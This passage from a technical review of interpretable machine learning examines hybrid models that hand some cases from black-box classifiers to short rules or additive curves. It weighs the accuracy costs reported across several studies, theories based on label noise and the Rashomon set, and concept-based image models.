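Free coverage is highest on the two datasets where the black box improves accuracy the least. Credit default shows why this is to be expected. A model can beat the constant guess of "no default" only on the customers for whom it predicts a default. Each correct default prediction gains one case, and each false alarm loses one. If 70% of these predictions were correct, every 100 would gain 70 cases and lose 30, a net gain of 40. A four-point advantage would then require the model to predict default for 10% of customers. It would agree with the constant guess on the other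 90%, so any short rule that could identify those customers would have a free coverage of 90%. The rules that cover 89–91% may be doing little more than identifying customers for whom the black box predicts no default.

Such rules can still be useful. Predicting "no default" for everyone would lower accuracy by four points, so the rules have to identify the customers for whom that answer is safe, and those customers get a reason they can check. But when rules cover 90% of cases without losing accuracy, it may be mainly because the black box rarely gives anything but the usual answer.

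The sentiment result is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Half the reviews are positive, so rules that always gave the same answer would be wrong about half the time on a typical sample.

### Where coverage costs accuracy

Wang and Lin tested four tables, with the same three kinds of black box and both rule-based and linear substitutes. On one table, the juvenile survey, two rules in front of XGBoost cover 80.0% of the children, and the hybrid is 90.6% accurate, compared with 90.4% for XGBoost alone. A linear substitute in front of AdaBoost covers 85.5% and also reaches 90.6%, compared with 90.3% for AdaBoost alone. These gains amount to two or three children in the test set, so they show only that the replacement did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

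On the census data, accuracy stayed almost constant until the simple model handled about 50% of cases. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell steadily from the start as the simple model took over more cases. One dataset records whether drivers accepted a coupon that an in-car system recommended, and the other records whether New York police officers frisked the people they stopped.

The shape of the frontier is a separate question from how much accuracy a fully interpretable model loses in total. The table compares the best black box with the best decision tree, rule set or rule list that has fewer than 30 rules or leaves.

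| Dataset | Best black box | Best tree or rule model | Difference | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 86.2% | 85.0% | 1.2 points | flat to about 50% |
| Juvenile delinquency | 90.4% | 88.6% | 1.8 points | flat to about 80% |
| Police stop-and-frisk | 70.2% | 67.9% | 2.3 points | steady fall |
| Coupon acceptance | 77.4% | 67.8% | 9.6 points | steady fall |

On the juvenile survey, a simple model can take over most cases without losing accuracy. The police data show no obvious range of cases where this is possible, yet replacing the whole black box lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point more than it does on the juvenile survey. A police department that wanted every decision to be readable would make about 2.3 more errors per hundred stops. On the coupon data, full replacement adds nearly ten errors per hundred drivers, and accuracy starts to fall as soon as the simple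 model takes over any cases.

Even the coupon result depends on the choice of black box. XGBoost scored only 70.3% on that dataset, seven points less than AdaBoost, and the best tree scored just 2.5 points below XGBoost. Wang and Lin fixed XGBoost at 800 trees with a low learning rate, which may have worked poorly on this dataset. The test set is also small, with about 400 drivers.

Wang's model of medical fundraising is the most expensive replacement in these studies. The neural network predicts with 96% accuracy which appeals will fail. A hybrid with seven rules and a coverage of 82% is 77% accurate. By the cost identity, the rules make

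$$\frac{96 - 77}{0.82} \approx 23$$

more errors per hundred appeals than the network would have made on the same appeals. In a test set of about 10,200 appeals, that comes to some 1,950 extra mistakes. Even if all of the network's own errors fell on the appeals it keeps, the rules could be right about no more than 77% of theirs.

Most of this loss may come from the difference in data rather than from interpretability. The network used a week of activity, while the rules used only the launch-day facts. A fair test would compare the rules with a black box given the same facts, but Wang doesn't report one. The 19 points therefore combine the loss from using readable rules with the loss from predicting a week early. An early warning of this quality might be useful to a patient who needs time to find money elsewhere. The 18% of appeals that the rules don't cover would still need the network's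 prediction a week later.

### Measuring on untouched data

Ferry and colleagues answer the objection about test data with their experiments. They held back a fifth of each of three datasets as a test set, and repeated this with five random splits. They used a separate validation set to tune each black box over 100 rounds and to compare about 100 settings for each hybrid method. They kept only the hybrids that no other hybrid beat on both accuracy and coverage in the validation set, and only then measured those hybrids on the test set.

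On two of the datasets, the census data and ACS Employment, HybridCORELS reached a coverage of about 0.7 with the same accuracy as the black box alone. ACS Employment describes 203,358 people in Texas, and the task is to predict whether each has a job. The result held whether the black box was a random forest, AdaBoost or gradient-boosted trees. Ferry and colleagues read it from plotted averages and do not set a margin for what counts as equal, so they could have missed a loss of a few tenths of a point.

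These results are the strongest evidence that simple models can take over some cases without losing accuracy, because the test sets are large and did not influence the choice of models. The simple models also cover more cases before accuracy falls than in Wang and Lin's census results, where it began to fall at about 50% coverage. Class imbalance explains some of the census result here, since always guessing the more common answer is right for 76% of people, but the black boxes improve on that by nearly ten points. It explains less of the employment result, because the rules predict both answers.

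Ferry and colleagues also print one employment model from each method, all fitted to the same split with AdaBoost as the black box.

| Method | Rules | Coverage | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Rule Set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion Rule List | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |

They picked these four examples for having the highest test accuracy at a coverage between 0.6 and 0.8. This is selection on test data, which the main experiment avoids. The effect should be small because the test set has about 40,700 people. The difference between 74.0% and 73.7% is about 120 people.

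The second and fourth models are nearly the same. Both predict that older women and older native-born people have no job, and that the household's reference person and that person's spouse have one if they have no disability. The random search behind the companion list found all four rules that the exact search chose, in a different order, and added a fifth for people with a cognitive difficulty, which accounts for the companion list's extra 2.8 points of coverage. On this split, the exact search had no advantage over the better of the two random searches. HybridCORELS did worse than the older methods in only one comparison, also on employment, when the coverage of its rules-first version rose above 0.85.

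The third dataset was COMPAS, with records of 6,150 defendants in Florida. On it, the rules-first hybrids were consistently more accurate than the black box alone at some intermediate level of coverage. The printed example, which uses the three-rule list shown earlier and a random forest for the remaining cases, has 42.7% coverage and is 68.1% accurate. Always guessing the same outcome would be about 55% accurate.

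The size of the gain is unclear, because Ferry and colleagues plot the random forest's own accuracy without giving the number. With about 1,230 defendants in each test set, chance can easily move a measured accuracy by a percentage point. We also can't attribute all of the gain to the rules, because rules-first training specialises the forest, which may then do better on its own cases than a forest trained to handle all defendants. The gain appeared mainly in the rules-first version, which fits this explanation.

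### Reviews and films

In the text experiments, each feature is a word, and the rules check whether a review contains it. Wang counts two rules in her sentiment model, but each is a list of words, with 19 words in total. The model labels a review positive if it contains at least one positive word, such as "delicious" or "friendly". Otherwise, a negative word, such as "bland" or "slow", makes it negative, and a review with no word from either list goes to the LSTM. Since "good" is on the positive list and the model checks that list first, it would label a review positive even if the customer wrote that the food was not good. Anyone can see this flaw by reading the model, and the hybrid was still as accurate as the LSTM.

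Wang and Lin tried the harder task of predicting whether any reader had marked a review as useful, using 25,901 Yelp reviews of doctors. The two classes are almost exactly equal in size, so a constant guess scores 50%. A rule-based hybrid with XGBoost covers 64.9% of the reviews and is 60.5% accurate, while a linear one covers 51.7% and is 61.3% accurate. As coverage rose, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster, so simple models can take over some of the reviews with little loss of accuracy, though the models predict usefulness only a little better than guessing.

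The rules for this task are short but hard to make sense of. One predicts that a review is useful if it contains "age" and doesn't contain "worth". Another requires "let" and excludes "occas" (a shortened form of words like "occasion") and "lab". A reader can check in seconds whether a rule applies, but probably won't know why it should work. The only justification for the rules, as for XGBoost, is that the patterns they use held in the training data.

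Their other text task was to predict from critics' reviews whether a film would make a profit of more than 30% of its budget. Of the 616 films, 386 fell short, so always guessing that a film would fall short scores 63%. Hybrid rule sets with low coverage did slightly better than the black box. The test set has only 124 films, each worth 0.8 points of accuracy, so a small advantage could be a difference of one or two films.

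### How strong were the black boxes?

The sentiment LSTM was a weak black box by the standards of 2026. It learned from about 800 short reviews and misclassified about 24% of the rest. Today the obvious choice would be a language model already trained on vast amounts of text. If the LSTM's errors were spread evenly, it would get about 21 of the 86 test reviews covered by the word lists wrong, so the lists could also get 21 wrong without lowering overall accuracy. A model with 95% accuracy would get about four wrong. Word lists that can't recognise "not good" would struggle to match that, so the share of reviews they could take over without losing accuracy would probably fall well below 43%.

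The black boxes for tabular data were more credible. Random forests and boosted trees were standard choices when these papers appeared, and Ferry and colleagues tuned theirs thoroughly. The choice of ensemble also has little effect on the results, at least when the ensembles are about equally good. When Pan and colleagues replaced the random forest with AdaBoost, the average accuracy of their companion lists over all levels of coverage changed by 0.6 points or less on seven of eight datasets, and by 1.3 points on the other.

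None of the experiments above uses a newer model for tables such as TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. A better black box would not necessarily reduce free coverage, because the cost identity involves only the cases that the rules take over. Suppose a new model made one fewer error per hundred people on the employment data. If the whole improvement fell on the 30% of people whom the rules leave to the black box, the hybrid would improve as much as the black box alone, and the coverage of 0.7 would still be free. If the improvement were spread evenly over everyone, the hybrid at that coverage would be 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the black box alone.

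The most recent study to retrain these methods did not measure how many cases the simple model could take over without losing accuracy. In 2026, Jabbar Zare and colleagues fitted Hybrid Rule Sets, Companion Rule Lists and both versions of HybridCORELS to the COMPAS, census and employment data, with about 10,000 training runs for each method. They were studying who receives the interpretable decisions, so they compared hybrids of similar coverage with one another. Their black box was an untuned random forest with trees at most ten questions deep. Repeating the experiments of Ferry and colleagues with a current black box would take little new software, since the methods that start from a finished black box need only its predictions.

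## Why is interpretability free in some places and expensive in others?

A rule can replace a black box without losing accuracy either because both models are nearly always right about the cases the rule covers, or because both are wrong about them equally often. The juvenile delinquency list of Pan and colleagues includes some of both. The black box's accuracy on the children covered by each rule is the rule's own accuracy plus the accuracy lost by using it.

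| Rule | Share of children | Rule's accuracy | Black box's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The first group is easy to predict because nearly all of its children have the same outcome. In the second and third groups, both models are wrong about a third of the time, which suggests that the survey answers don't determine what these children do. In the fourth, the black box seems to use a pattern that the rule misses, but the group is tiny. If the test set was a fifth of the survey, it held about 21 of these children, so the 19-point gap between the models comes to four children.

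Replacement can also preserve accuracy because the black box has overfitted its training data. Where replacement lowers accuracy, the reason may be that the simple model has poor features.

### Easy cases

The rule is right for 93.3% of these children, so even a perfect black box would be only 6.7 points more accurate on them, or 5.6 points more accurate over the whole survey. Because this group is easy to predict, replacing the black box with the rule could reduce accuracy only slightly. It didn't reduce accuracy at all because the black box couldn't predict the exceptions either.

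In some tasks, the goal is to find the exceptions. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, trained a readable model to detect credit card fraud. Among 71,202 transactions, it caught 97 of 123 frauds and raised ten false alarms. A rule that called every transaction legitimate would miss every fraud, but it would make only 87 more errors, lowering accuracy by 0.12 percentage points. Coverage appears to reduce performance very little here because accuracy gives a missed fraud the same weight as a false alarm.

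### Noisy cases

Label noise means that cases with the same features can have different outcomes. Whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on whether he finds a job next spring, which no model can determine from his record. Semenova, Chen, Rudin and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that such noise makes a simple model more likely to match the best complex one.

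Their argument uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 described the "Rashomon effect" of many different models fitting the same data about equally well. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $L(f)$ the error rate of a model and $f^*$ the best model in the class, the set for a margin $\gamma$ is

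$$R(\gamma) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \gamma \}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$, the Rashomon set contains all models in the model class that are within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class in this set.

Label noise could enlarge the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, because it shrinks the differences between their error rates. Suppose noise flips each label with probability $\rho$. A model that was wrong about a share $e$ of the original labels is wrong about a share $\rho + (1-2\rho)e$ of the new ones. At $\rho = 0.2$, error rates of 10% and 15% become 26% and 29%. The better model's lead shrinks from five percentage points to three, so a set that allows models within four points of the best now includes both.

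Semenova and colleagues add the analyst's reaction to noise. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors, which is $e(1-e)$ for a model with error rate $e$. Higher variance allows a larger gap between a model's training error $\hat{L}(f)$ and its true error. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the Rashomon set satisfies

$$L(f) - \hat{L}(f) \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}},$$

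where $n$ is the number of training cases, $|R|$ the number of models in the set and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance among them. Take 1,000 cases, a million models and $\delta = 0.05$. If noise raises $\sigma^2$ from 0.09 to 0.19, the limit on the gap rises from 6.6 points to 9.1.

An analyst who sees this gap in cross-validation will switch to a simpler class of models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that this happens even when the process that generated the data is complex. A larger share of the models in the simpler class are nearly optimal, because the number of bad models grows faster than the number of good ones as a class gets larger.

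*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) treats a large Rashomon set as a certificate that simpler accurate models exist. The Rashomon set can be seen as a region in a space of complex functions. If that region is large enough to contain a ball around some function, and a simpler function lies in that ball, then the simpler function is also in the Rashomon set.

Evidence supports the separate steps. When Semenova and colleagues added label noise to four real datasets, the gap between training and test error grew for decision trees of a fixed depth, and cross-validation selected shallower trees. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio was larger in simpler model classes. They also prove this for decision trees under some assumptions, and cite estimates that real datasets have between 8.0% and 38.5% label noise.

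The weakest point seems to be the assumption that simple functions can come close to complex ones. This may be true of a smooth curve and a slightly less smooth one, but it is much less obvious for a list of three rules and a random forest. If no short list comes close to any good forest, having many good forests doesn't imply that a good short list exists. The pressure to simplify also weakens as data accumulate, with the limit falling from 9.1 points at 1,000 cases to 0.8 at 100,000. And noise shrinks a better model's lead without removing it, so a complex model may still be more accurate than a simple one even when no model does well.

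One suggested sign of a large Rashomon set is that many different algorithms score about the same. Wang and Lin's results fit this: AdaBoost and XGBoost had very different scores on the coupon data, where full replacement lost the most accuracy, and similar scores on the census data, where it lost little. Wang's results for diabetes readmission are harder to reconcile with the theory, because the outcomes look noisy, yet rules could replace the black box for few patients without losing accuracy. One possibility is that the signal is spread across many weak predictors, which a long additive score could combine but four or five rules cannot.

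Noise also affects how much free coverage benefits the people it covers. Semenova and colleagues find that pattern diversity, the average disagreement between the distinct sets of predictions made by models in the Rashomon set, tends to rise with noise. In a noisy region, another equally accurate rule might therefore have given many of these people the opposite answer.

### When the black box overfits

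A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data, and a simpler model may then do better on new cases. This may have happened in a heart disease benchmark that Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce, where XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.851 and plain logistic regression reached 0.895. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Poor settings for XGBoost could also explain the difference.

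Ferry and colleagues offer a theory of why a hybrid might overfit less. Their toy example is a grid of 36 small squares. A complex model can give each small square either of two colours, so there are $2^{36}$ complex models, about 69 billion. A simple model covers the middle with four larger squares, each the size of four small ones, and has $2^4$ possible colourings. A hybrid uses the simple model in the middle and the complex one on the 20 small squares around it, which leaves $2^4 \times 2^{20} = 2^{24}$ possibilities, about 17 million. With fewer candidates, it is less likely that a bad one fits the training data by luck.

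They then prove a general bound. Let $N_c$ and $N_s$ be the numbers of possible black boxes and simple models, $C$ the coverage and $M$ the number of training cases. Assume that some hybrid is always right, that its region is known in advance, and that training picks a hybrid with no training errors. The probability that the chosen hybrid's true error exceeds $\epsilon$ is then at most

$$N_c\big(C + (1-C)e^{-\epsilon}\big)^M - (N_c-1)\,C^M + N_s\big(1-C + Ce^{-\epsilon}\big)^M - (N_s-1)(1-C)^M.$$

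The two terms with $N_c$ bound the chance that a bad black box fits every training case in its region, averaged over the number of cases that fall there. The terms with $N_s$ do the same for the simple model. If the region isn't known, we have to sum the bound over all possible regions.

Ferry and colleagues averaged the bound over all error levels $\epsilon$ to see which coverage it favours. Their simple models were the roughly $3 \times 10^{18}$ decision trees, three questions deep, that can be built from 200 yes-or-no features. The averaged bound was lowest at an intermediate coverage, which they call a "sweet spot". A larger class of black boxes moves this point towards lower coverage, because a more complex model needs more cases to learn from. More training data moves it towards higher coverage, because the black box then needs a smaller share of the cases.

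They warn against taking the exact values literally, because the bound is loose and real coverage has to be estimated from data. The bound is also trivial when coverage is 0 or 1. At 0, it exceeds 1 because it treats a simple model with no training cases as certain to fail, even though that model would make no predictions. The same happens with the black box at a coverage of 1, so the formula can't be used to compare a hybrid with a black box alone.

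The textbook bound for a single class of models, $N e^{-\epsilon M}$, does allow the comparison, and it favours the black box. With 500 training cases spread evenly over the toy grid and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the chance of ending up with a bad model is at most about one in 75 billion for the black box alone. Ferry and colleagues' formula gives a bound of 11% for the hybrid, partly because it still counts all $2^{36}$ colourings for the black box, although the hybrid's black box colours only 20 squares. Applying the textbook bound directly to the $2^{24}$ hybrids gives a smaller figure than for the black box alone, so the toy example supports hybrids better than the theorem does.

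Assuming a perfect hybrid is also a problem because it rules out noise. On most of the tabular datasets where rules have replaced a black box without losing accuracy, no known model is close to perfect. The evidence that replacement corrects overfitting is weak too. In Ferry and colleagues' experiments, it comes only from COMPAS, where specialising the black box may explain some of the gain.

### Better features

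Noise depends on the model's inputs. The outcomes of Wang's medical appeals were far noisier for rules limited to data from the day of launch than for a neural network given a week of activity. If a hospital adds a more informative test, a one-line rule might be enough where nothing worked before.

The form of a feature matters too. A linear formula that includes age must raise or lower the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for each year of age. Rudin (2025) says in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that she knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model where this is appropriate. The risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off. A curve allows that, and the reader still has only one graph to look at.

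Software can also search for useful features. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that builds readable features with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal signals into features, most of which are inactive for any given input. The model was more accurate than the interpretable models it was compared with on nearly all the datasets. It matched all the baseline black boxes, including XGBoost, on two datasets and fell slightly short of XGBoost and random forests on another. However, the model is only as readable as its features, which come from a neural network.

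Sometimes no single simple model fits the whole dataset, but several would if each covered its own area. Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand (2026), in *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models*, illustrate this with data that would take either a high-degree polynomial or seven flat or straight pieces to fit. In their method, each simple model applies to cases within a certain distance of a reference case, such as a typical client of an insurance company. One more simple model handles all other cases, so there is no black box.

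Neighbourhoods can overlap, so several models may cover the same case, and training penalises each one that predicts it wrongly. If two models still disagree about a new case, the method reports the ambiguity and leaves the decision to the user. Diaby and colleagues report results on real data that are competitive with some opaque models. The gate is less convenient than a condition such as "over 40", because a distance computed from many features is harder to check by hand.

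### Is there a general trade-off?

Breiman thought that accuracy usually requires complexity, and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the "Occam dilemma". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. In the 2019 journal version of her paper against explaining black boxes, Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. In a narrower 2025 restatement, she says that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes for most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. She excludes vision and language, where the label is not random (a picture of a chair always contains a chair) and complex neural networks clearly perform better.

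Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because he compared black boxes with the wrong simple models. He had linear formulas and trees from CART, but modern programs can search for the best small tree. She also counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper as simple, including additive models, which add up one curve per feature.

Her experience supports this. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power engineers could read the logistic model, they could point out problems in the data, and correcting these improved accuracy, a benefit that comparisons on a fixed dataset don't measure.

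On some tabular datasets, interpretable models match black boxes. In the benchmark that Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce, the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that can include terms for pairs of features, had an AUC of 0.928 on the census data, against 0.927 for XGBoost. On credit card fraud, both scored 0.981. Garouani and colleagues cite a study of real policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and another on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were slightly more accurate.

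In a more systematic comparison, interpretable models did perform worse than black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tuned four kinds of black box and scored them on 20 random splits of each dataset. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, which means they would misrank 83 of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. An additive model reached 0.900 (100 pairs misranked) and a linear model 0.883 (117 pairs). The additive model, which can fit curves, therefore closes half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes.

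Selbæk and Hammer attribute the other half to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and a better additive model might have closed some of the gap. The 0.917 is also an average over four black boxes. An owner would choose the best one, so replacing it would probably lower AUC by more. The figure covers only the eight classification tasks among their 13 datasets, which they selected for having many continuous features, so it may not carry over to tables of yes-or-no answers.

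Their main experiment gives a further reason to consider additive models. They rebuilt predictions from SHAP explanations by averaging each feature's contributions into a curve and adding up the curves. These predictions had an AUC of 0.895, slightly below that of the additive model fitted directly to the outcomes. Someone who plans to understand a black box through one curve per feature could instead fit an additive model, whose curves describe it exactly. They would lose the black box's use of interactions, which the SHAP curves leave out anyway.

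Interpretable models seem to fall further behind black-box models when the outcome is a number than when it is a category. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares XGBoost with additive models on 24 datasets. XGBoost was ahead of the basic additive model on 12 of 14 numerical tasks but on only five of ten classification tasks. Scoring may be part of the reason, because classification accuracy changes only when a prediction switches between yes and no, while a numerical score changes with every small improvement. Nobody tuned the models for each dataset, so XGBoost's lead could be larger in practice.

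The same study uses models called CALMs to try to recover the interactions in readable form. These models give a feature several curves and use simple conditions to choose between them. For bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals to the prediction and the day-off curve subtracts 122, whereas a plain additive model has to average the two.

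On tasks where XGBoost had beaten the additive model, CALMs with at most two conditions per curve closed a median of 37% of the gap for numerical tasks and 31% for classification. Allowing three conditions raised these figures to 49% and 41%, but it also raised the median number of interactions a reader has to follow on numerical tasks from 4.5 to 9.6. So interactions account for some of the performance lost by using the additive model, but adding them in a readable form still gives the reader more to follow.

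Much of the disagreement is about what counts as simple. One of Selbæk and Hammer's datasets has 57 features, and an additive model for it can need 57 curves. That model might just meet Rudin's standard of fitting on a sheet of paper, but Wang and Lin's users, who accept only very short models, would probably reject it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables, finds that explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, lead on numerical tasks. Anyone who insists on a rule list may therefore lose more accuracy than these comparisons suggest. The study also reports an "interpretability tax", meaning that methods that optimise for sparse models take much longer to train.

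Better optimisation may not help the shortest models either. In Schwartz and colleagues' experiments on hybrid trees, exact search lowered the training objective without improving results on test data. Still, as Rudin points out, a poor CART tree doesn't prove that no good tree exists.

### Locating the gap

All these measurements average the loss in predictive performance over a whole dataset. An average loss of one point could mean that predictions get slightly worse for every kind of case, or that they get much worse for a few kinds and stay as good for the rest. Partial replacement lets us distinguish these possibilities, because the cost identity applies to each covered group separately.

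In the juvenile survey, all of the loss from using the four rules falls on the 16% of children outside the first group, and it averages about seven points for them. Someone who saw only the overall loss of 1.1 points would miss the option of replacing the black box for the other 84% without losing accuracy. On the coupon data, where accuracy fell from the start, the loss appears to be spread widely. An AUC difference of 0.017 between an additive model and a black box could reflect either pattern.

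The gate that assigns cases to the interpretable model or the black box limits how precisely we can locate the loss in performance. If the cases where the black box does better can't be described briefly, the gate's rules will group them with other cases, and the loss will look more evenly spread than it is.

Even so, knowing roughly where the gap lies helps decide how to address it. If the black box does much better on its training cases than on new ones, its owner should try a simpler or better-tuned black box before crediting the rules with an improvement. If both models often fail on new cases, as they do for the second and third groups of children, new information about those cases would probably help more than a more complex model. If only the rule fails, as in the fourth group, the black box must be using something that the rule leaves out, and a single extra condition might supply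 it.

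## What can be done when simple rules on the raw inputs are not enough?

Short rules did poorly on the coupon data and could replace the black box for few of the diabetes patients, perhaps because the signal is spread over many weak features. They fail on photographs because the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing. Researchers have responded by combining the interpretable model and the black box in every prediction, by writing rules about named attributes instead of pixels, and by using a language model to edit the rules.

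### Sharing every prediction

Wang and colleagues' Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE) predict $f(x) = \sum_j \pi_j(x_j) + \kappa(x)$, where each $\pi_j$ is a curve for one feature and $\kappa$ is a correction from boosted trees.

Training fits both parts by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_j \lVert \alpha_j \rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{\text{leaves}} (1 + w^2).$$

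$L$ is the prediction error, and $\alpha_j$ holds the coefficients of feature $j$'s curve. The $\lambda_1$ penalty can set all of a feature's coefficients to zero at once, which removes that feature from the readable part. The $\lambda_2$ penalty grows with the number of leaves in the trees and with the square of the amount $w$ that each leaf adds to a prediction, so it limits the black box.

Both parts start at zero. In each round, the algorithm holds the trees fixed and adjusts the curves once, feature by feature. It then fits one small tree to the remaining errors and adds a fraction of that tree's output to $\kappa$. The algorithm repeats this until the fit stops improving.

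Wang and colleagues tested eight numerical tasks. They report squared error as a share of the outcome's variance, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The last column gives the $R^2$ of PIE's additive part divided by the $R^2$ of the whole model.

| Dataset | XGBoost | PIE | Additive model fitted alone | PIE's additive part | Interpretable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
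| Electrical grid | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.82 |
| Wine quality | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.675 | 0.672 | 0.68 |
| Protein structure | 0.361 | 0.359 | 0.681 | 0.691 | 0.48 |
| Blog comments | 0.371 | 0.492 | 0.595 | 0.756 | 0.47 |
| Crime | 0.143 | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.778 | 0.24 |
| Appliance energy | 0.420 | 0.448 | 0.833 | 0.891 | 0.20 |

PIE comes close to XGBoost on most of these tasks and is far more accurate than an additive model on several. On appliance energy, though, the trees account for most of PIE's predictive power, so calling them a refinement understates their role.

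In the crime row, an additive model fitted alone explains 91% of the variation and PIE explains 92%, so a fully readable model was nearly as good. Yet PIE's own additive part explains only 22%, because the trees account for variation that the curves could have explained.

### Why the split is not unique

This can happen because the same predictions can be split between the curves and the black box in many ways. Suppose a model predicts how much a person earns above some base salary, in thousands of dollars, from whether the person has a doctorate and whether the job is in California. Each cell below gives the curves' contribution plus the black box's.

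| Person | Prediction | Split A | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | −2.5 + 2.5 |
| Doctorate only | 10 | 10 + 0 | 0 + 10 | 12.5 − 2.5 |
| California only | 20 | 20 + 0 | 0 + 20 | 22.5 − 2.5 |
| Both | 40 | 30 + 10 | 0 + 40 | 37.5 + 2.5 |

A doctorate is worth 10 in split A, nothing in split B and 15 in split C. All three splits make identical predictions, so we could not choose between them however much data on earnings we had. In general, adding any function of a single feature to that feature's curve and subtracting it from $\kappa$ leaves every prediction unchanged.

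We can choose between the splits by requiring the residual $\kappa$ to average zero among people who share a value of either feature. If the four kinds of people are equally common, only split C qualifies, because its residuals of $-2.5$ and $+2.5$ cancel within each of these groups, for example among Californians. Split C also has the smallest mean squared residual. A doctorate adds 10 outside California and 20 inside it, and the 15 in split C is the average.

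PIE uses penalties instead of this constraint. They favour some splits between the curves and the trees over others, but the preferred split depends on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Wang and colleagues choose those values by predictive error, which doesn't distinguish between the splits. When they allowed the curves at most eight features, the error on the grid data stayed at 0.045 while the interpretable share fell from 0.82 to 0.33. The trees had evidently absorbed the effects of single features, so $\kappa$ can't be interpreted as measuring only interactions.

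The easiest fix is to fit the additive model first and then fit the trees only to its residuals, as Sani and colleagues did in 2020 for numerical outcomes. If the trees then reached PIE's accuracy on the crime data, the interpretable share would be about 0.98.

People may not mind if a small part of a prediction comes from a black box. Wang and colleagues showed 57 students a PIE breakdown with six feature contributions and a black-box term that made up 10% of the prediction. The students rated it almost as easy to understand as a linear model with seven features, and easier than one with 14. Ratings fell when the black-box term rose to 40%, which students called "vague and not as trustworthy". The students had no way of knowing that the same prediction could be split differently.

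### Concepts in place of pixels

Curves and rules both need features that a reader can understand. For images, these can be concepts, which are attributes that people have a name for, such as "striped wing". Schwartz and colleagues' tree for identifying birds took its concepts from a concept bottleneck model. Training such a model usually requires someone to label the concepts in every training image.

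Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid most of that labelling by starting from a finished network. Let $\phi(x)$ be its embedding of an image, the list of numbers that it computes just before its final prediction. For each concept they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it, from any dataset, and fit a linear boundary between the two sets of embeddings. The direction $c_i$ at right angles to this boundary represents the concept, and an image's score on it is

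$$s_i(x) = \frac{\langle \phi(x), c_i \rangle}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}.$$

A sparse linear model $g$ then predicts the label from the scores. When the concepts aren't enough, a hybrid version freezes $g$ and trains a residual model $r$ on the whole embedding, so the prediction is $g(s(x)) + r(\phi(x))$.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
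| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| 200 bird species | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Malignant skin lesions (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |

The skin result needs only eight concepts, and the weights agree with medical knowledge. For instance, a blue-whitish veil counts towards malignancy. On CIFAR-100, a readable model built on 170 general visual concepts loses 18 points, and the residual recovers 16 of them.

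That recovery is less impressive than it looks. Both parts are linear in the embedding. Write $D$ for the matrix that turns an embedding into concept scores, $w$ for the weights on the scores and $v$ for the weights of a linear classifier on the embedding, which is what the original model was in the CIFAR experiments. If the residual's weights are $v - D^\top w$, then

$$w^\top D\,\phi(x) + (v - D^\top w)^\top \phi(x) = v^\top \phi(x),$$

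and the hybrid is the original classifier again, whatever the concept weights $w$ may be. Nonsensical concepts would permit the same accuracy. This is the split problem over again, and the order of training is all that gives the concepts priority. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that in practice the residual mostly steps in when the concepts give the wrong answer. They also say that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and suggest borrowing PIE's penalty to limit it. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a variant that feeds the scores and the embedding into one classifier side by side, and notes that the extra connection makes the model less faithful to its concepts.

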